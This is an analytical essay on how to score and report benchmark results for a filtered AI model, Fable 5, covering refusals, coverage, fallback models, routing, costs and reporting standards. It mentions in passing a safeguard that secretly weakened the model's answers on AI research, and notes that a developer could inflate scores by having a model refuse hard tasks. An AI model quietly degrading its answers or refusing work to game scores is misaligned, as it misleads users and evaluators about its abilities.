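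Manski's method also gives bounds for the difference between two groups, which we need to rank models. Opus 4.6 refused no questions on PubMedQA and scored 76.6%. Fable 5 could have scored anywhere from 65.0% to 85.0%, so it might have finished anywhere from 11.6 points behind to 8.4 points ahead. If both models had refused 20% of the questions, the possible differences would have spanned 40 points.

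Bounds this wide show how much of a conclusion comes from the model's answers and how much from the evaluator's assumptions. They may seem too cautious, since nobody expects a strong model to fail every question its filter blocks. They don't include sampling error, which the evaluator has to add.

### Accuracy and coverage

Research on selective classification has a simpler convention for systems that don't answer everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied programs that sort items into categories but can decline some of them, an idea they trace to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. They describe each program by its coverage, which is the share of items it classifies, and its risk, which is its average error on those items. In the notation used for refusals, coverage is 1 − *r*, and risk is 1 − *a* if every error counts equally.

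Neither answered-only accuracy nor coverage is enough on its own. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a program can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting everything. Similarly, a developer could raise a model's answered-only score by making it refuse difficult tasks. Reporting coverage exposes this. With coverage included, Fable 5's results are 96.6% accuracy at 83% coverage on MedQA and 67% accuracy at about 0.5% coverage on RareBench. Few readers would consider the RareBench result strong at that coverage.

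Safety filters are only partly comparable, because they block questions based on subject, while most of the methods El-Yaniv and Wiener reviewed reject an item when the program is uncertain about it. Rejecting uncertain items usually makes the program more accurate on the rest, so its user gives up coverage to gain accuracy. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applies this tradeoff to neural networks. The user sets a maximum error rate, and the program is meant to answer as many items as possible without exceeding it. Blocking more questions with a safety filter may not improve accuracy on the others at all.

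Coverage also depends on the evaluator's software. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 through two harnesses, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time with the Pi harness and 16.8% with Claude Code. Two evaluators could therefore publish answered-only scores for the same model and benchmark that cover quite different sets of tasks.

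### Whether Fable 5 beat its rivals

Okonkwo and colleagues claim that once they exclude refusals, Fable 5 equals or beats every other model on every benchmark. They also claim that excluding refusals moves it from last place to first on each test with a substantial refusal rate, but this conflicts with their own figures. With refusals counted as zero, Fable 5 was last on MedQA, PubMedQA and RareBench, but already first on both versions of MedXpertQA and second on PathVQA.

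A more serious weakness of the first claim is that it compares Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered with its rivals' accuracy on all the questions. In the table of image results, for example, Opus 4.8's PathVQA score is 21.6%, which is 37 correct answers out of the full test's 171 questions. The column's label, "n=100", can give the impression that Opus 4.8 was scored on only 100 questions, but that is the number Fable 5 answered, and no whole number of correct answers out of 100 gives 21.6%.

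Scoring every model only on the questions that Fable 5 answered would fix this. Okonkwo and colleagues logged all the replies, so they could rescore the models without rerunning them. Their published totals are enough to settle some of the comparisons.

Fable 5 would still lead on both versions of MedXpertQA if the models were compared only on the questions it answered. It got 295 image questions right, while GPT-5 got 269 right on the whole image test and can't have got more than that on part of it. The same is true of the text version, where Fable 5 had about 1,414 correct answers and GPT-5 about 1,338. In general, a model that leads with its refusals counted as zero must also lead on the questions it answered. The MedXpertQA results are the study's strongest for Fable 5, although its lead on the image questions shrinks from 13 points to between 6 and 7 when refusals count as zero.

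The MedQA results don't show whether GPT-5 or Fable 5 is more accurate on the 1,051 questions Fable 5 answered. Fable 5 got 36 of them wrong, for an accuracy of 96.6%, with a confidence interval from 95.3% to 97.5%. GPT-5 made 51 errors on the full exam, so its accuracy on the same 1,051 questions was between 95.1% and 99.2%, depending on how many of those errors were among them. If GPT-5's errors were spread evenly over the exam, about 42 would be among them, and Fable 5 would lead by roughly half a point. Given Fable 5's confidence interval, a lead that small could be due to chance.

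The published figures also don't show whether Fable 5 did best on the questions it answered in PubMedQA and PathVQA. On the 800 PubMedQA questions that Fable 5 answered, it scored 81.3%, while Opus 4.6 could have scored anywhere from 71% to 96%. On PathVQA, Fable 5 answered roughly 100 questions and got 29 right. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 each got fewer than 29 right on the whole test, so Fable 5 must have beaten them on the questions it answered. But Opus 4.8 got 37 right, and all 37 could have been among the questions Fable 5 answered.

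When several models have filters, comparing them only on the questions they all answered can remove much of the test. If three models each refuse a different fifth of the questions, only two-fifths remain. The comparison also covers only the subjects that the filters allow. On a drug-development test called TxBench-PP, Fable 5.1 answered 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio decided that a numerical comparison with Claude Opus 5 would be difficult and mostly described differences in how the models reasoned.

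### Whether the refused questions were easier

The unfiltered rivals' answers to the refused questions also suggest whether the answered-only score, *a*, is too high or too low. If the rivals do better on the refused questions than on the others, the filter has probably removed easy ones, and the tested model would have scored higher than *a* on the full test. If they do worse, *a* is probably too high.

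On MedQA, Okonkwo and colleagues found that all three rivals correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions Fable 5 missed. Fable 5 refused 222 of the 258 and answered the other 36 incorrectly. At most 36 of the 215 were therefore wrong answers, so all three rivals correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 refused questions (about 81%). Leaving out refusals removed many questions that were easy for comparable models.

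This result doesn't show that the refused questions were easier than average, because nearly all of MedQA is easy for these models. The rivals missed 51, 64 and about 73 questions. If no two of them missed the same question, all three were right on 85% of the exam, and if their errors overlapped as much as possible, all three were right on 94%. On the refused questions, all three were right on somewhere between 81% and 97%, so those questions could have been easier or harder than the rest. Separate scores for each rival on the refused and answered questions would show which.

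Okonkwo and colleagues also report that only 34.6% of Fable 5's misses on PubMedQA, and 13.0% on the MedXpertQA text questions, were questions that all its rivals got right. They take the decline to mean that refusals on these tests were less selective. A simpler explanation is that the tests are harder. No rival got more than 55% of the MedXpertQA text questions right, so there were far fewer questions that all three could have answered correctly.

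The MedQA figure can still narrow Manski's bounds. If Fable 5 would have got at least 179 of the refused questions right, its score on the full exam would have been between 93.8% and 97.2%, instead of between 79.7% and 97.2%. The assumption is reasonable but not certain, since Fable 5 might have got a few questions wrong that all its rivals got right.

Rival models' results are a less reliable guide to the tested model's ability in the subjects that worry developers most. Anthropic says it built strong biology safeguards because Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. If the tested model is much better than its rivals at the work its filter blocks, their results will underestimate how well it could have done.

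### A mix-up in the RareBench refusals

The prompt for RareBench told the model it was a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist. After Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, Okonkwo and colleagues suspected this role might be the cause. They sent the refused cases again with a neutral prompt that listed the patient's features and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,011 again and answered 104.

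The study also breaks the refusals down by the four collections from which RareBench draws its cases, and attributes these rates to the original prompt. They almost certainly come from the re-run. The group sizes in the breakdown add up to 1,115, the number of cases in the re-run, and the rates work out to exactly 1,011 refusals. Comparing the group sizes with the totals that Chen and colleagues give for each collection shows what probably happened under each prompt:

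| Collection | Cases | Refused, original prompt | Refused again, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 624 | 622 |
| LIRICAL | 370 | 369 | 315 |
| HMS | 88 | 82 | 40 |
| MME | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| Total | 1,122 | 1,115 | 1,011 |

The Marfan syndrome cases also support this reading. Okonkwo and colleagues mention three in the LIRICAL collection, and Fable 5 answered two of them. Under the original prompt it answered only one LIRICAL case in total, so at least one of those two answers must come from the re-run.

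In the corrected figures, Fable 5 named the correct disease first in 41 of the 104 cases it answered in the re-run, or 39.4%. Its rivals scored 20.9% to 27.7% on the full benchmark. Okonkwo and colleagues warn that the 104 cases are not a representative sample, but still take the result as a sign that Fable 5 does well on the cases it answers. Only two of the 104 come from RAMEDIS, a collection of inherited metabolic disorders that supplies more than half of RareBench. Without the rivals' scores on the same 104 cases, the higher score could just mean that those cases were easier to diagnose.

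The second conclusion, that the wording of the prompt had little to do with the refusals, holds for RAMEDIS but not for the HMS collection. In RAMEDIS, the neutral prompt recovered two of 624 cases. In the HMS collection, where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults, it recovered 42 of 82. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain so many, because Fable 5 had answered only six of the 88 HMS cases the first time. Okonkwo and colleagues advise doctors and researchers that a simpler prompt will fail about nine times out of ten, but it worked for about half of the refused HMS cases.

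## Letting another model answer the refused tasks

If refused tasks are left out, each filtered model is scored on a different, shorter test. If a fallback model answers them, the evaluator can again score the whole test. In the with-fallback score, (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*, the term *rb* makes the score realistic for many users, but it comes entirely from the fallback model's work.

### Whose score it is

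People who use Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps mostly want to know how often the answer will be right, whichever model wrote it. The with-fallback score estimates this directly if their questions resemble the test's. It also doesn't require guessing how Fable 5 would have done on the questions it refused.

The objection is that readers take a score printed beside a model's name as a measure of that model, but part of this score depends on a fallback model that somebody has to choose. In the invented 100-task exam from the background section, replacing a fallback model that got 12 of the 20 blocked tasks right with one that got 19 would raise the score from 84 to 91 without any change to the tested model.

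Anthropic's API allows many such differences. An evaluator can choose the fallback models and give each one its own reasoning settings, or let Anthropic choose. If Anthropic chooses, the fallback model depends on which filter blocked the request, and it can change whenever Anthropic changes its recommendations. Two careful evaluators could therefore publish different with-fallback scores for the same model.

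The with-fallback score also hides much of the damage from an overly broad filter. Suppose *a* is 90% and *b* is 60%, and the developer extends the filter to another 10% of the tasks. The refusals-as-zero score falls by 9 points, but the with-fallback score by only 3. A developer whose customers look only at the with-fallback score has less reason to fix the filter.

These objections apply more to the label than to the score. The score is the right one for the many people who use this combination, and "Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as fallback" is an accurate label for it. Labeling it only "Fable 5" is misleading if Opus 4.8 answered a substantial share of the tasks.

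### Leads over the fallback model and over rivals

Suppose the evaluator also gives the invented exam to the fallback model alone. It gets 64 of the 80 tasks that the tested model answered, and the same 12 of the 20 blocked tasks, for a total of 76. The tested model with its fallback scored 84. The 12 marks from the blocked tasks are in both totals, so they cancel out, and the whole 8-point lead comes from the other 80 tasks. If *b*′ is the fallback model's accuracy on the tasks that the tested model answered, the lead is:

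[(1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*] − [(1 − *r*)*b*′ + *rb*] = (1 − *r*)(*a* − *b*′)

On the 80 answered tasks, the tested model's accuracy was 90% and the fallback model's was 80%. That 10-point lead shrinks to 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on the whole exam. The more tasks the filter blocks, the closer the two scores get, however good the tested model is. After the July relaunch sent more prompts to Opus 4.8, for example, Fable 5's lead over it on Mercor's software engineering test roughly halved, to 9.5 points.

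The refused tasks cancel out exactly in a comparison of two runs only if the fallback model scores the same on them in both. The scores can differ because of chance, a different reasoning setting, or a switch of models partway through a task.

When Fable 5 is compared with any model other than Opus 4.8, the points Opus 4.8 earned as its fallback don't cancel out, so they count in full. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.8 supplied 37.62 of the 93.18 points that Vals AI recorded for Fable 5, or about 40%. A ranking that puts this score next to a rival's is partly comparing the rival with Opus 4.8. The ranking may also treat the two models unequally, because a rival tested without a fallback can lose the point for a blocked question, while Opus 4.8 gets a chance to answer the questions blocked for Fable 5.

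### Artificial Analysis's test of Fable 5

Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting with Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. The combination scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, nearly 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from another developer. It had the highest score on 5 of the index's 10 tests. Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of all tasks, and in 9% of the questions on each of Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience.

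Opus 4.8 ranked second on the index. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 3.5 percent, apparently meaning points. If all tasks had equal weight, the lead on the tasks Fable 5 answered would have been 3.5 ÷ 0.92, or 3.8 points, so the fallback barely affected this comparison.

Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 depends much more on the tasks Opus 4.8 answered. Opus 4.8 scored about 61 on the whole index. If it did equally well on the 8% of tasks it took over, it supplied about 5 of Fable 5's 64.9 points, which is roughly the size of the lead. If refusals had counted as zero, Fable 5 might have been level with GPT-5.5 and behind Opus 4.8. This estimate is rough because the index combines several kinds of score and gives its tests different weights.

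On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, which came second. If Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused with its usual accuracy of just under 46%, it contributed about 4 points to Fable 5's score. Fable 5's own answers would then account for about 49 points, so it would probably still have come first if refusals had counted as zero.

The same result gives a range for what Fable 5 would have scored without filters. Its score would have been at least 53% if it did at least as well as Opus 4.8 on the refused questions, and about 58% if it got all of them right. A with-fallback score can therefore provide a much tighter lower bound than counting refusals as zero, as long as the fallback model is no better than the tested model on the blocked subjects. Anthropic reports 59.0% for the unfiltered Mythos 5, slightly above the top of this range, so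 the filters probably don't account for the whole gap between the two scores.

Artificial Analysis has since made the fallback part of the entry's label. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the release of Claude Opus 5 in July, compares the new model with an entry "set to max reasoning with fallback", evidently Fable 5, which had 60 points on the index to GPT-5.6 Sol's 59. Readers can tell from the label that a second model may have contributed, but not which model it was or what share of the tasks it answered. The company's launch report gave both details. Both can change, as they did with the August update to Fable 5's biology filter, so the same label could now describe a different combination.

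### ProgramBench and the claim of first place

The with-fallback score is hardest to defend when the filter blocks everything, as it nearly does on ProgramBench. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard developed this test, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. In each of its 200 tasks, the model can run an existing program and has to write a new one that produces the same outputs from the same inputs.

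Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that the model rejected every task in this test, scored zero and still topped the ranking. The refusals are well supported. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows that Fable 5 had a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, which fits Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity filter.

Fable 5's reported first place on ProgramBench is doubtful. Machine Heart's report cites no statement from the benchmark's developers. Vals AI announced at launch that Fable 5 was first on "every coding benchmark with a scored Fable 5 result", but the five benchmarks it listed did not include ProgramBench.

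A model also can't score zero and rank first under the same scoring rule unless every other model scored zero too. When *r* is 1, the refusals-as-zero score is 0, the answered-only score is undefined because there are no answers to average, and the with-fallback score equals *b*. An entry called "Fable 5" could then rank first only by repeating Opus 4.8's result, apart from chance variation between runs. Machine Heart has probably combined the zero from one rule with a ranking from another. If the ranking did exist, it was evidence that Opus 4.8 was good at ProgramBench but wasn't evidence about Fable 5's ability.

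Machine Heart also attributes the refusals to the safeguard that secretly weakened Fable 5's answers on AI research, but that safeguard originally produced no refusals.

### Tasks that two models share

On a question-and-answer test, each answer usually comes from one model. On a task with many steps, the fallback model may take over a job that the tested model has half finished. If the filter blocks each step with probability *q*, the share of *n*-step tasks with at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table uses a *q* of 1%:

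| Steps in the task | Tasks with at least one refusal | Steps done by the fallback model if it keeps the task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 500 | 99% | 80% |

If the tested model resumed work after every refused step, the fallback model would do only 1% of the steps, however long the task was. Whether the fallback model keeps the task after a refusal therefore matters a great deal, and current tests are long enough to make this a practical concern. Artificial Analysis's index now includes office automation tasks with a limit of 50 turns and simulated business projects with a limit of 500.

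The table's figures are calculated as if refusals were equally likely at every step of every task. In practice refusals cluster in certain subjects, so a filter with the same average refusal rate would interrupt fewer tasks but interrupt those more often.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much mixed tasks can affect a result. The company tested Fable 5.1 with both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallback models, then worked out the scores again with every fallback-assisted task counted as a failure:

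| Test | Fallback-assisted tasks | Score with fallback | Assisted tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On SRE Bench, these percentages correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), and the combination solved 32 of the 195 assisted tasks (16%). More than half of the 60 successes in the headline score therefore involved a fallback model. The fallback models also helped on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the combination solved 16 of the 23 assisted tasks.

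The lower success rate on assisted SRE Bench tasks doesn't show that the fallback models were bad at them. The assisted tasks may have been longer and harder than the rest, so Fable 5.1 might have struggled with them as well.

Neither column measures Fable 5.1's own contribution. The right-hand column records a failure even if Fable 5.1 did 49 steps of a 50-step task and a fallback model did the last, while the middle column gives full credit even if Fable 5.1 did only one step. The evaluator could count the steps each model did, but one step may contain the idea that solves the problem and another may only list the files in a folder.

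### What the fallback model inherits

A fallback model that takes over partway through a task has the earlier conversation, including the results of completed tool calls. It doesn't get the tested model's hidden reasoning or an unfinished tool call, even when the API streams the reply and passes on the partial text.

Reasoning from earlier turns usually doesn't carry over either. Anthropic says that only Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and the Mythos models of the same generations can read Fable 5's reasoning records, so the API removes those records before an Opus model takes over. Opus 4.8 would have access to the files that Fable 5 had changed on the test computer, but it might not have Fable 5's reasons for the changes or its plan for the next steps.

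Switching models partway through a task could make it go worse than if either model had worked alone. Opus 4.8 might repeat a test that Fable 5 had already run, or misunderstand a half-finished piece of code. It could also benefit from a good start that it wouldn't have made itself. A with-fallback score on long tasks therefore depends on the handover as well as the two models, and an evaluator can't reproduce it by running the fallback model from the beginning on the refused tasks.

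### Sticky routing and repeated runs

After a conversation falls back, Anthropic's API records which model answered and sends later requests in the same conversation directly to that model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids paying to retry Fable 5 on every turn when the filter would probably block it each time. The API keeps the record for about an hour.

A single block early in a task can therefore send most of the remaining work to the fallback model, as in the last column of the table of steps. But Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort, so the tested model may get another request at any time. A task lasting several hours could switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and back.

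Sticky routing may also affect repeated runs of one task. The API stores a fingerprint (a hash) of the conversation so far and the name of the model that answered, and applies this record across the customer's whole organisation. If the filter blocked the first message, a new run that starts with exactly the same message within the hour could match the fingerprint and go straight to the fallback model. A run blocked later is less likely to cause this, because the conversation then includes the model's replies, which usually differ between runs.

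Suppose a filter blocks an opening message half the time, and an evaluator makes five attempts in a row. If the attempts were independent, the fallback model would answer 2.5 of them on average. If the first block also sent every later attempt to the fallback model, that model would answer about 4 on average, so the evaluator would overestimate the refusal rate and might conclude that the filter was more consistent than it is.

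The routing applies only to requests that ask for a fallback, so an evaluator can measure *r* cleanly on short questions by running the tested model without one. The evaluator can then send the refused questions to the fallback model separately. Together, these runs also give *a* and *b*, so all three scores can come from the same data. For long tasks, this method doesn't replace a run with the fallback on, because it leaves out the handover. Evaluators who need repeated runs with the fallback on could wait more than an hour between runs or slightly vary the opening message.

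### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests models on long professional tasks, and its results for Fable 5 separate the work that Opus 4.8 took over from the rest. Experts contributed projects they had already completed in their own jobs, such as analysing medical data or designing machine parts. The model works on a remote computer for up to five hours. A program then compares the model's output files with a reference the model never sees, and a task counts as passed only if it gets full credit.

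The evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, so they had to search the logs to find the affected tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports these pass rates:

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched by the fallback | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | – | – |
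| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% | 15.8% |

The article also says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which doesn't fit the table. If all of Fable 5's figures came from one run, its overall rate would be a weighted average of 22.8% and 17.6%. An overall rate of 22.0% would then mean only about 15% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8, whereas sending it 35% would have given 21.0%.

The scores of 22.8% and 23.8% probably cover only the tasks that were not diverted. The public set has 152 tasks, and 101 is the only group size within that total at which whole numbers of passes round to both scores. Fable 5 would have passed 23 of these 101 tasks and GPT-5.5 would have passed 24. That leaves 51 diverted tasks, or 34% of the total, which agrees with the reported "about 35 percent", and nine passes out of 51 round to the 17.6% in the table.

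On these counts, Fable 5 passed 32 of the 152 tasks, or 21.1%, so the published 22.0% must come from a different calculation. Sun and colleagues ran some of the models more than once. In their results table, Fable 5 has a pass rate of 20.9% on a group of 55 tasks, which equals 11.5 passes. A single run can't produce half a pass, so the 22.0% is probably an average over repeated runs, while the split between untouched and diverted tasks describes one run. I reconstructed this from rounded percentages, but it explains the figures much better than a diversion rate of 15%.

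Opus 4.8 alone passed 24 of the 152 tasks. If 16 of those were among the 101 untouched tasks, as its 15.8% implies, it passed 8 of the 51 that Fable 5's filters diverted. The Fable 5 entry passed 9 of those 51. By the same subtraction, GPT-5.5 passed about 12, so the diverted tasks were no harder for it than the others. The switch seems to have brought Fable 5 down to roughly Opus 4.8's level on the diverted tasks, but the numbers are small, and at its usual success rate Fable 5 would have passed only two or three more.

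*Claude's Benchmark Problems* claims that Fable 5 ranks highest on questions it answered without fallback. But in the paper's own figures for Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 was ahead on those tasks too. It led by only one task, so the two models seem about equally good at them. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 7 points on the tasks without fallback and by about 5 on the full set in the same run, close to what the cancellation formula predicts.

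The benchmark's current leaderboard makes this analysis harder. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists each model's reasoning effort, software, running time and output tokens, but not how many tasks another model took over. Claude Opus 5.5, which also has safety filters, is among the leaders with a pass rate of 43.4% in Claude Code. A quarter of the 122 tasks are in health, medicine or the life sciences, where filters are most likely to trigger. Readers can't tell whether another model completed some of the tasks counted in the 43.4%.

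### What a fallback run costs

The cost of a fallback run also combines two models' prices, because Anthropic charges for each attempt at the price of the model that made it. In June, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8.

If the filter blocks a request after the model has started to answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the output already written. If the filter blocks the request before any output, the charge depends on the reason. As of September 2026, Anthropic bills for these early refusals in biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, to deter people from probing the filters on a large scale. Early refusals in cybersecurity are free.

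In Anthropic's example of a fallback record, Fable 5 used 535 input tokens, and Opus 4.8 used 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens. At the June prices, a thousand such requests would cost about $8.70 if the cybersecurity filter triggered the fallback. They would cost about $14 if the biology filter did, because Fable 5's input would add $5.35. An evaluator could miss this extra charge, because the main token count in the reply covers only the attempt that produced the answer, while the full amount is in the list of attempts.

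Switching models during a long conversation adds another cost. An API can cache the conversation so that the model doesn't have to process it from the beginning on every turn. For Fable 5, writing to the cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading from it. Each model has its own cache, so a switch means writing the whole conversation again. Anthropic refunds this cost through a "fallback credit", but evaluators who program their own retries have to claim it.

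The fallback model is usually cheaper, so a run with fallback can understate what the tested model would cost if it did every task itself. Even so, Artificial Analysis paid about $2,200 to run Humanity's Last Exam on Fable 5 with its fallback, more than for any model it had tested before. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the average cost per task on the company's index as $2.75 for Fable 5, $2.03 for Opus 5 and $1.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

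On Agents' Last Exam, Machine Heart reports an average cost per task of $15.70 for Fable 5 and $3.80 for GPT-5.5. The totals in Sun and colleagues' table give about the same ratio. The combination of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 therefore cost about four times as much as GPT-5.5 and passed slightly fewer tasks. Opus 4.8 was apparently involved in a third of the tasks.

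## What a published result needs to state

A filtered model's score depends on the model, its filters and its fallback model, and the developer can change the filters or the fallback without renaming the product. Anthropic, for example, added a cybersecurity filter to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 and retrained its biology filter in August. A June score and a September score for "Fable 5" are therefore for different products, and readers can tell which one was tested only if the evaluator gives the test date.

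### Mercor's tests before and after the relaunch

Mercor, a company that runs a set of benchmarks for professional work, tested Fable 5 both before its June launch and after its July relaunch. Its APEX-SWE benchmark covers software engineering. Half the score comes from integration tasks, in which the model builds and connects systems, and half from observability tasks, in which it diagnoses faults from the records of a running system. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives the June results, and Mercor compared them with the new ones in July:

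| APEX-SWE | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.00 |
| Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.34 |
| Overall | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |

Observability accounts for 9.7 of the 10.7 points lost. Mercor gives the June score a margin of error of 6.2 points. If the July score has a similar margin and the two runs were independent, chance could explain a difference of up to about 9 points, so the fall is probably real.

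Mercor blames the new cybersecurity filter, which sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, but didn't publish how many tasks were affected. Its June results allow a rough check. Opus 4.8 scored 26 points below Fable 5 on observability, so if the diverted tasks were of average difficulty, the filter would have had to divert about 74% of all observability tasks to lower the score by 19.3 points. That rate is high, but close to the 9 in 12 debugging tasks that failed to reach Fable 5 on BridgeBench the same month. A lower rate would be enough if Opus 4.8 is unusually weak on the diverted tasks, or if switching models partway through a task also lowered the score.

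The pattern of scores is also consistent with Opus 4.8 having handled much of the July run. In June, Fable 5 was the only model Mercor had tested that scored higher on observability than on integration. In July it scored lower on observability than on integration, like all the others.

Mercor's other benchmark, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks in law, banking and consulting. Fable 5 solved 246 of them in June and 243 in July. This is evidence against a general decline, because a model that had become worse at everything would probably have solved noticeably fewer of these tasks in July.

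Mercor can reasonably conclude from the June results that the filter lowered Fable 5's score on professional tasks very little, but the results are much weaker evidence of how often the filter triggered. Fable 5 scored 45.0% and Opus 4.8, the fallback model, scored 42.5%. If the filter had sent every task to Opus 4.8, the score would have fallen by only about 2.5 points, which is less than the margin of error. The filter may therefore have interrupted many tasks without noticeably changing the score.

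Kilo, a company that sells a programming assistant, held that the relaunched Fable 5 was the same model as before whenever users reached it. Mercor could test this with its logs by comparing Fable 5's success rates in the two runs on the tasks it handled without the fallback model both times. If the rates were the same, the filter and the fallback would account for the overall drop. If the rate had fallen on those tasks too, something else must have changed, such as the model or the testing software.

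The baseline can also change. Mercor gave Fable 5's original APEX-Agents score as 45.0% in its June article and 43.6% in its July article. The original model's average number of steps per run also changed, from 22.6 to 14.3. Mercor may have rerun the test or recalculated the results. The new score in July was 43.3%, which Mercor reports as a fall of 0.3 points, but a reader who compared it with the June article would see a fall of 1.7 points.

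User votes are another possible check. On Arena, people choose the better of two anonymous replies, and the site converts their choices into ratings. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmark records, listed Fable 5 at 1510 in June, six points above Claude Opus 4.6. It is unconfirmed whether the rating held steady after the relaunch. Even a steady rating would be weak evidence about the filter, because the rating covers conversations on every subject and the July filter mainly affected code.

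### Sessions, tasks and attempts

A published result also needs to state what its refusal rate is a percentage of, because the rate can vary widely with what is counted. For Fable 5, a single filter could produce Anthropic's estimate of under 5% of sessions, Artificial Analysis's 8% of index tasks and Vals AI's nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Imagine a filter that blocks every request about biology or cybersecurity and nothing else. On a test made up entirely of such questions, the refusal rate is 100%. On an index where they make up 8% of the tasks, it is 8%. If 4% of everyday sessions touch on those subjects, the filter triggers in 4% of sessions. In general, the overall rate is a weighted average:

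*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *w*₁ is the share of tasks in the first subject and *r*₁ is the refusal rate in that subject. The overall rate depends on the test's mix of subjects as well as on the filter, so a reader who knows only that rate can't predict how often the filter will block a different mix of work. A published result should therefore give the refusal rate for each subject.

Counting by session or by request can give very different rates for the same work. If a filter blocks one request in a session of 50, it has blocked 2% of the requests but affected 100% of the sessions. The testing software can also change the rate, as LatchBio found with Fable 5.1.

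When a benchmark is run more than once, readers can also confuse attempts with tasks. Vals AI reports that fallback models assisted Claude Fable 5.1 on "23 of 267 tasks" in Terminal-Bench 2.1. But Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) describes a benchmark of 89 tasks, which the company runs three times per model, so the 267 must be attempts. The 23 assisted attempts could come from as few as 8 tasks, nearly all of them blocked every time, or from 23 tasks blocked once each. The share of tasks affected is therefore between 9% and 26%. The difference matters to users because trying again may get them past an occasional block but not a consistent one.

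### A minimum record

An evaluator could prevent most of these misunderstandings by publishing a short record with each score. The table shows two such records, one for the invented 100-task exam from the background section and one for Vals AI's test of Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is among the best-documented public results.

| Item | Invented exam | Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
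| Model and date | Invented, so none | Fable 5.1, published 1 September 2026; date of the run missing |
| Filter version or date | Invented, so none | Missing |
| Fallback setting and model | On; one weaker model | On; Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but each one's share is missing |
| Refusal rate and unit | 20 of 100 tasks | Fallback used in 23 of 267 attempts (8.6%) |
| Refusals by category | Missing | Missing |
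| Refusals-as-zero score | 72% | 79.03% |
| Answered-only score | 90% | 86.5% (calculated) |
| With-fallback score | 84% | 85.02% |
| Retries | None | Number missing |
| Mixed tasks | None | Missing; at most 23 attempts |
| Safeguards-off score | None; between 72% and 92% if other answers stay the same | None from Vals AI |

Vals AI didn't publish the answered-only score, but readers can calculate it from the other figures. Fable 5.1 scored 79.03% on 267 attempts, which means it succeeded 211 times without help. It made 244 attempts without help, so its answered-only score is 211 ÷ 244, or 86.5%.

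Readers can calculate all three scores from four counts: attempts, refusals, attempts the tested model got right on its own, and refused attempts that succeeded with the fallback model's help. These are 100, 20, 72 and 12 for the invented exam, and 267, 23, 211 and 16 for Fable 5.1. An evaluator with little space could print these counts instead of three percentages, and readers could apply whichever rule they preferred.

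The 79.03% figure only approximates what a user without a fallback would get, because a model working alone might recover from a refused request by trying another approach. The number of mixed tasks would show how often this could happen.

A published result should report any retries, because software can make them without anyone noticing. Vals AI ran the benchmark with a program called Terminus 2, which requires replies in JSON format and prompts the model again if the JSON is missing or invalid. An empty refusal contains no JSON, so a rule meant for badly formatted replies could also cause the program to retry a refused request.

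The run date matters most for scores that stay online. Anthropic has announced its filter changes by date, so the run date is usually enough to identify the filter version. Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard is dated 1 October 2026, but its score for Fable 5, 80.52%, is the same figure that Vals AI announced on 9 June. A reader could easily think it was measured after the July and August filter changes.

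A published result should state the benchmark's version as well as the date. Fable 5 scored 75.15% on the Vals Index in June, but its page on the Vals AI site later listed 66.54%. Vals AI had since replaced several of the index's tests, some with much harder ones. Without the version number, a reader might blame the filters for a drop that comes largely from the new tests.

### What evaluators publish now

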